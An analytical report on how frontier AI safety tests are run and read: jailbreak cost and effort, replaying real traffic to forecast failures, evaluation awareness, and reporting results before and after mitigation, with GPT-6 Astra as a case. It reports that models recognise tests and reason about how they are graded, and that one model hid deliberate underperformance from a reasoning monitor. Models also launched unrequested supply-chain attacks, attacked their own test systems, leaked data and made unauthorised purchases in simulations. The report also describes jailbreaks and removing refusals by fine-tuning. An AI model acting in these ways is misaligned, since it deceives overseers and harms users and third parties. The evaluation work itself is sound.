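In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked for biological misuse on one system. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new technique. Because both systems were jailbroken, a success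 rate alone would not have shown this roughly fortyfold difference in time.

Progress was uneven. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to break on other kinds of harmful request than on biological misuse, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI's Xander Davies said breaking the latest models took about 30 minutes for some providers and about five hours for others. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company put into its defences.

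A time like 7 hours is a single observation and depends partly on luck. If a team were equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment and needed 7 hours on average, it would still find one within 45 minutes about 10% of the time. The figure also applies only to the first person to find the jailbreak. Once that person publishes it, others can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice may be able to use a published one instead.

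For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

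Since all four models faced the same attacks, this comparison avoids many of the problems with success rates. But the $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak with one toolkit, not the price of a jailbreak that someone found. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A skilled attacker could do much better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The definition of a universal jailbreak also excludes a technique that works on 70% of requests, which might be all an attacker needs.

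The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because OpenAI blocked those specific attacks and FAR.AI tested the model after its release. The two results suggest that a model can withstand an automated search costing thousands of dollars and still be vulnerable to a few experts.

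Developers have begun to report effort too. OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That total doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need. More usefully, OpenAI's card plots the model's worst-case success in resisting jailbreaks against the attacker's budget, which shows how quickly the defence weakens as that budget grows. OpenAI cautions that the results vary more at high budgets, where a single mistake by the model or the grader counts as a failure, and it calls them directional rather than definitive.

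### Failure rates in ordinary use

Tests with difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a failure. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning the conversations people have with its products. A score of 0.90 on those prompts does not mean that one in ten conversations goes wrong.

To predict how a new model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI now replays past ChatGPT conversations with it, as Williams and colleagues did. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It also forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from GPT-5.5's 0.05% of responses to 0.07%, and that forbidden responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These two changes were the only statistically significant ones, and the evidence for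 them is fairly weak because OpenAI allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing several categories.

Williams and colleagues also used OpenAI's difficult prompts to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates, based on the relationship they fitted between earlier models' test scores and actual failure rates. Replaying conversations gave a better forecast in six of nine content categories. This advantage is modest, but replaying needs no such fitting and also covers misbehaviour for which OpenAI has no difficult prompts.

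Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the simulation by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Simulation is hardest for agents, which read files, run commands and use other services as they work. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4-based judge tried to tell the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. At first the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model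 had the original session, a copy of the code and records of past responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. A more capable judge might still notice a difference.

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

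These forecasts cover only the traffic used to make them. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, any of which a malicious user might prefer. A sample of ordinary conversations also contains few determined attackers. Replayed traffic and adaptive attacks test different things, so a good result on one cannot replace the other.

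The model settings used in a test can also make its results more relevant to ordinary users or to attackers. In its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting and safety tests at the lowest, because most people use the lowest. This is sensible for forecasting ordinary use, but an attacker can choose a higher setting, so the safety scores may not apply at the setting where the model's abilities are most dangerous.

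### Noticing a test and acting differently

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It would make a safety score misleading if it caused the model to behave better. There is much more evidence that models recognize tests than that this recognition improves their behavior.

Models can tell most tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also used the model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought its behaviour was being tested, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

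| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Mentioned being in a test (behaviour tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row measures an ability, since the second copy was asked a direct question. GPT-5.2 may not have asked itself that question while it was working. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style format. Still, based on these figures, a model that behaved well only when a conversation looked like a test would pass nearly every test and could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations.

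For replayed conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. This accuracy is another advantage of replaying traffic, but replaying cannot help with dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary conversations.

Awareness can also change during training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The rise itself shows only that the model recognised tests more often, but such a rise could improve a safety score without making a model safer in real use. If a model misbehaved in 10% of the scenarios it took for real and never when it recognised a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by almost a fifth, from 9.8% at 2% awareness to 7.9% at 20.6%.

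Newer models may show evaluation awareness even more often. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure is not directly comparable with the 20.6%, because the rate depends on the tasks, the reasoning setting and the detection method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the awareness findings into account.

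Some evidence suggests that noticing a test affects how models behave. AISI used an automated monitor to examine more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found a few cases in which models noticed the test and acted differently. It found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming. Using an automated judge, Williams and colleagues also found that test awareness and metagaming influenced the model's decisions more often in behaviour tests than in replayed conversations.

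Both findings rely on the model's written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide. A model might mention that a scenario looks artificial but act as it would have anyway. It might also recognize a test without writing anything about it, and this problem will get worse if models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

A more convincing experiment changes the model's awareness and leaves the scenarios alone. If testers can identify the pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test, they can suppress it and run the test again. Suppressing any pattern might disrupt the model, so they also need a control run in which they suppress an unrelated one. Here is an invented example with 500 scenarios:

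| Condition | Runs with misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 10 | 2.0% |
| Unrelated pattern suppressed | 12 | 2.4% |
| Awareness pattern suppressed | 30 | 6.0% |

The control accounts for only 2 of the 20 extra failures, so awareness probably hid the rest. A developer who reported only the 2.0% would understate the danger by a factor of two or three.

Testers could not get the same answer by excluding the runs in which the normal model mentioned the test. Suppose it mentioned the test in 100 of the 500 runs and behaved well in all of them. All 10 failures would then fall in the other 400 runs, for a failure rate of 2.5%. That is still far below 6%, possibly because the model also recognized the test in many of those runs without saying so.

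If misbehaviour had stayed near 2% with the awareness pattern suppressed, the original score would be more credible, though not certain, because testers might have suppressed only part of what the model uses to recognize a test. Testers can also make the scenarios more realistic, but this may change how tempting it is to misbehave, making the cause of any difference in scores harder to identify.

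### Signs that a result will carry over

For claims about attackers, the report should say who attacked the system, what they knew about its defences and whether they could change their approach after each failure. "Four experts who knew how the filters worked spent 40 hours each and found no universal jailbreak" is much more informative than "attacks succeeded 2% of the time", because readers can compare the experts' knowledge and effort with the skill and patience of a likely attacker. If the testers find a jailbreak and the developer blocks it, the testers should then try to get around the fix, because close variants of the attack may still work.

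To support claims about ordinary users, testers should take prompts from recent conversations with a similar product and state which users and features the sample leaves out. They should report results from deliberately difficult prompts separately. For both kinds of prompt, they should measure how often the model detects the test and, where they have access to its internal activity, whether suppressing this detection changes its behaviour.

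Monitoring after release is the most direct check on a forecast, but only if the developer measures the same thing before and after. Williams and colleagues fix their grading instructions before release and apply them to real conversations afterwards. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts this way because it had changed its simulation method too much. Developers also have to monitor for failures that nobody predicted. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release, but Williams and colleagues established this only in retrospect.

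## Reading pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results together

Bowen and colleagues argued in March 2025 that developers should report both capability scores and refusal rates, because the two results together show which kinds of release are reasonable. Readers who see only a capability score can't tell whether the safeguards work, and a refusal rate alone doesn't show what happens if they fail.

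Pre-mitigation results still matter when a model's refusal rate is high, because attackers can recover the abilities that refusals hide. They can bypass the refusals with jailbreaks or remove them with fine-tuning, and a thief or a dishonest employee may obtain the weights of a version that was never trained to refuse.

### The four cases

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether the pre-mitigation version has dangerous abilities and whether the post-mitigation version refuses dangerous requests. The developer's safe options then depend on the form of access. With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's computers and every request goes through the mitigations. With fine-tuning access, customers can also train the hosted model on their own examples, which may weaken its refusals. With open weights, anyone can download the model and remove its mitigations.

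| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Hosted access and open weights are both likely to be safe. | Release may still be safe, but the mitigations need work before a more capable model arrives. |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Hosted access may be safe with restrictions. Fine-tuning access needs highly reliable safeguards first, and the weights must stay private. | The developer should not release the model in any form until the mitigations improve. |

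Refusals matter much less for open weights than for hosted access, because users can remove them by fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama models on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 99% of the harmful requests in a public benchmark to refusing none, while its accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions fell only from 54% to 52%. Hosted models can have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. At the time of the study, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, so refusal rates for the standard version were weak evidence of what a malicious customer could do.

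### A demonstration on four models

Bowen and colleagues tested the scheme on four leading models of the time. They had no access to the pre-mitigation versions, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from the chemistry part of the WMDP benchmark, which the released models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, graded the answers.

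| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous questions | Verdict if 60% accuracy is too high | Verdict if up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% | No release yet | Release may be safe, but mitigations need work |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Hosted access with restrictions | Release likely to be safe |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Perhaps even open weights | Perhaps even open weights |
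| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Perhaps even open weights | Perhaps even open weights |

Raising the danger threshold from 60% to 80% changes the verdict on GPT-4o from "no release yet" to "release may be safe", although its test results are the same. Lowering it to 50% would classify Claude 3.5 Sonnet as dangerous. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call both the 60% accuracy threshold and their 20% compliance threshold arbitrary. Justifying an accuracy threshold would require evidence from outside the exam about how much real harm a person could do with a model that scores at that level.

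The compliance rates come from only 39 questions, so the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers (4 versus 6). The 95% Wilson intervals are 4% to 24% for 4 answers and 7% to 30% for 6. Both include the 20% compliance threshold, so the test can't establish that any of the three more cautious models is below it. The test does show that GPT-4o complied more often than the others, since about 20 answers out of 39 gives an interval of 36% to 66%.

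Placing o1 in the "refuses" column also overstates how consistently it refused. Bowen and colleagues say that hosted access to a dangerous model may be safe if the model refuses consistently, but o1 answered roughly one in seven to one in ten dangerous questions, and the testers had not tried a jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers separately test how well mitigations resist attack, and o1 would have needed such a test before anyone could rely on its refusals.

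The judge is another source of doubt. When Bowen and colleagues gave the 39 questions to Llama 3.2 3B, they recorded it as refusing 84% of them and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. They acknowledge such inconsistencies and trust the multiple-choice scores more.

The suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe with open weights has the weakest support. Their accuracy scores are lower bounds, and anyone with the weights could train the models further on chemistry. Claude would have reached 60% with about 20 more correct answers. The demonstration is best read as an illustration of the method, as the paper presents it.

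### Objections to reporting both

Bowen and colleagues argue that tests should guide planning as well as support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. Some people hold that one good argument is enough, so a developer could stop testing after showing either that the model has no dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses to use one. Both kinds of results are useful for planning, however, because refusal rates for a harmless model show whether the mitigations will be ready for a dangerous one, and capability scores for a well-protected model show how bad a failure would be.

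A safety argument based on refusals alone is incomplete, because nobody can say how reliable a safeguard has to be without knowing what the model could do without it. An argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability can be sufficient for the current release if the tests were thorough. In that case, refusal results for that model may be of limited use for planning, because mitigations don't always work equally well on the next model. In MakeMePay, a game in which a model plays a con artist, mitigations clearly reduced the payments that o1-preview obtained, but OpenAI found no clear effect for o1. The post-mitigation version of o1 received payments in 27% of games, 3 percentage points more than the pre-mitigation version, though it took slightly less money overall.

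Another objection is that capability tests underestimate what models can do, since someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating scores as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. They add that this uncertainty makes pre-mitigation tests more necessary, because policymakers still have to prepare for the worst case.

That is a fair defence of running the tests, but a lower bound on a model's ability can only show that the model belongs in the "dangerous ability" row. Placing it in the other row requires an upper bound, which no test provides. The advice about open weights depends on that other row, and a developer cannot take weights back after releasing them. A report of "no dangerous ability found" should therefore state how hard the testers looked.

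Testing for dangerous abilities can also create a security risk if it requires making a helpful-only model that would not otherwise exist. Bowen and colleagues answer that developers can protect this model with strong security and restricted access. Their Llama experiment also suggests that a helpful-only copy adds less danger than it seems to, because a thief who can fine-tune a model can easily remove the refusals from stolen weights of the released version. The extra risk comes mainly from having more copies and more people with access to them.

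By 2026, the testing itself had become a risk that Bowen and colleagues did not discuss. In an evaluation that OpenAI describes, UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access, switched off its cyber classifiers and authorised it to attack a simulated network. The model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. AISI said it may have contributed by not explicitly telling the model how it could use the internet. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. These risks are a reason to isolate such tests, but if developers skipped them, they would discover the same behaviour only after release.

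The last objection is that the scheme covers only misuse, where a person asks for something harmful, and not misalignment, where a model pursues something its users and developers did not want. Bowen and colleagues concede this and call for additional tests.

A misaligned model could also distort the capability results by deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. With an 80% danger threshold, that drop would change the model's classification from dangerous to safe. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide an ability from this kind of monitor, not that it has done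 so on its own initiative.

### Two ways of crediting refusals

The o1 system card shows what can go wrong when a developer combines pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results into one rating. OpenAI kept o1's overall post-mitigation risk rating equal to its pre-mitigation rating out of caution, but it lowered the rating for radiological and nuclear weapons because the released model refused.

OpenAI had nine specialists question a pre-mitigation model about these weapons. They rated 32 of their 42 conversations as low risk and 10 as medium. Four of the conversations were initially rated high, but further reviewers lowered those ratings. The post-mitigation o1 refused all the medium and high prompts, and OpenAI rated it "Low".

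OpenAI concluded that the released model "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing such weapons, though its tests used no classified information. "Did not assist" would have been more accurate, because the model evidently still had relevant knowledge. The released o1 scored 70% on 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert knowledge of radiological and nuclear topics, and OpenAI describes o1's scores as stable before and after mitigation. If each of the 10 medium-risk conversations counts as one independent case, 10 refusals are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. OpenAI does not mention any attempt to get around the refusals.

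In the same card, OpenAI treats similar evidence about chemical and biological weapons differently. Outside experts tried to design new weapons with the pre-mitigation o1 and rated 22 of 34 scenarios medium risk and 12 low. OpenAI kept the chemical and biological rating at medium, even though the post-mitigation model refused many dangerous biology questions.

Neither rule affected o1's release, because OpenAI's policy allowed it to deploy a model rated medium. But if a pre-mitigation model had been rated high, the cautious rule would have prevented its release even with good evidence that its safeguards were excellent, because the post-mitigation rating would also have been high. Under the other rule, refusing a small set of prompts might have been enough to justify release, although that is weak evidence that safeguards work. Since 2025, OpenAI has covered capability and safeguards in separate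 reports, which avoids having to choose between the two rules.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version is limited to defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, and blocks the creation of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers would have access to the strongest cyber capabilities.

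Under Bowen and colleagues' scheme, Astra is a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it for the public. They would recommend hosted access with restrictions, which is roughly what OpenAI chose.

The evidence for the ability is strong. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

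Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven challenges at the top level. These results suggest that Astra's ability has limits, which a single label such as "Critical" doesn't show. They don't refute the Critical rating, since the failures may reflect harder targets or less time.

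UK AISI instead tested whether Astra would attack systems that nobody had asked it to attack. It reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks compromise a piece of software to reach everyone who installs it. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), a pre-release version of Astra launched them in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

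These results are easy to misread when a reader sees only one of them:

| Result for Astra | What it measures | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber rating | What testers could get the model to do | That members of the public can get the same help |
| Public version refuses advanced cyber requests | What the mitigations are meant to block | That the model lacks the ability, or that nobody can get round the refusals |
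| Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | What the model does unasked in one setting without classifiers | How often the public version would attack real systems |

Refusal scores don't predict the AISI result because there was no harmful request for the model to refuse. No one can calculate the public rate from 29.2% without knowing how often ordinary tasks resemble the simulation and how many of the attacks OpenAI's classifiers and monitors would stop.

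The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may partly reflect greater skill. If the rates count completed attacks, as The Next Web describes them, they depend on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose both models started an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol completed 16% of its attacks while Astra completed 73%. The rates would then be 6.4% and 29.2%. Astra would be more dangerous because of its skill, but no more inclined to attack. To separate inclination from ability, the testers would need to count attempts as well as successes.

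In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* puts the number of more serious flags at 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. Astra can therefore behave better than Sol in everyday coding and still launch more unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation.

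OpenAI also deliberately gave models a chance to cheat in some extremely difficult hacking exercises by attacking the surrounding test system. It reports that Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from a lack of failures, and AISI's result a few weeks later showed that the warning was justified.

### Finding out which safeguard does the work

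Comparing results with and without a single mitigation can show how much it contributes. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions could lead them to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised purchases or leaking data. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy | Reduction (points) |
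|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely affected Astra's, so most of Astra's advantage comes from the model itself. Someone who saw only the results with the policy would know that Astra did better but not why. Astra leaked data in 4.3% of cases without the policy and 4.5% with it, so asking for confirmation apparently does little to prevent leaks, and more work is needed there.

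OpenAI's jailbreak tests on Astra are among the few that run both versions on the same model, which avoids the problem of separate post-training. But OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that protect the public product, and says they measure only one layer of its defences. A system whose model fails against 8% of attacks and whose classifier misses 10% of harmful answers has a combined failure rate of 0.8% only if the two fail independently. They may not, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier. Measuring how well the layers work together therefore requires a test of the whole system.

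### When refusals hide a crossed threshold

OpenAI's biology tests on Astra show how the treatment of refusals can decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI reports both the plain score and a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is the upper end of the refusal bound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out instead. Applying that method to OpenAI's figures gives the middle column here:

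| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as correct | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 60% | 63% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41% | 43% | 45% | 54% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48% | 57% | 63% | 36% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% | 86% | 90% | 80% |

Scoring refusals differently does not change the verdict on the first three tests. On the fourth, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Its score is well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong (38 of 60, or 63%), but above the threshold if they are excluded (38 of 44, or 86%). A company that counted refusals as wrong could truthfully report that its model had not crossed the threshold, but the report would mislead readers about the model's ability.

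OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra on more advanced biological skills. That version did slightly better than the standard one at predicting which coronaviruses can enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) but worse at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Both versions scored well below the thresholds, which were 0.75 for the first task and 0.60 for the second. Neither version did better on both tasks, so it was sensible to test both and use the higher score for each task.

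### What companies have to report

Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers report dangerous abilities before mitigation, refusals after mitigation, and how well the mitigations resist attempts to bypass them. At a minimum, a company should say publicly whether a model has crossed each danger threshold. If details would help attackers, the company would share them confidentially with a government body, which would publish a summary. Governments would also have the right to test pre-mitigation models directly.

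Threshold reports are a reasonable compromise for dangerous subjects, but Astra's result on tacit knowledge shows that "crossed" or "not crossed" means little unless the company also says how it scored refusals. Reporting how far the score was from the threshold and how much effort went into elicitation would help readers a great deal while revealing little to an attacker.

Legislators have not always asked for both kinds of result. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm but did not explicitly call for tests before and after mitigation. The European Union's AI Act leaves such details to a code of practice. The second draft of the code called for a report comparing a model's risk with and without mitigations, and separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. Bowen and colleagues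 welcomed the draft but warned that later versions might drop these requirements.

The final code, published in July 2025, kept the comparison in a slightly different form. Companies that sign it agree to compare a model's serious risks with mitigations in place against the risks when the model is fully elicited, and to explain how they ran and scored their evaluations. Signing is voluntary. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary. Full elicitation is a demanding standard, and it matters because a weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities would make both its risks and the benefit of its mitigations look smaller than they are.

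Practice has improved since Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation models. SecureBio had access to a helpful-only version of Astra, and AISI could test without the cyber classifiers. But access is still incomplete. OpenAI reports that AISI did not finish testing how well monitors can oversee Astra when it works as an agent. In some long hacking simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. An outside evaluator can have the right version of a model and still lack the time or records to check the developer's conclusions.
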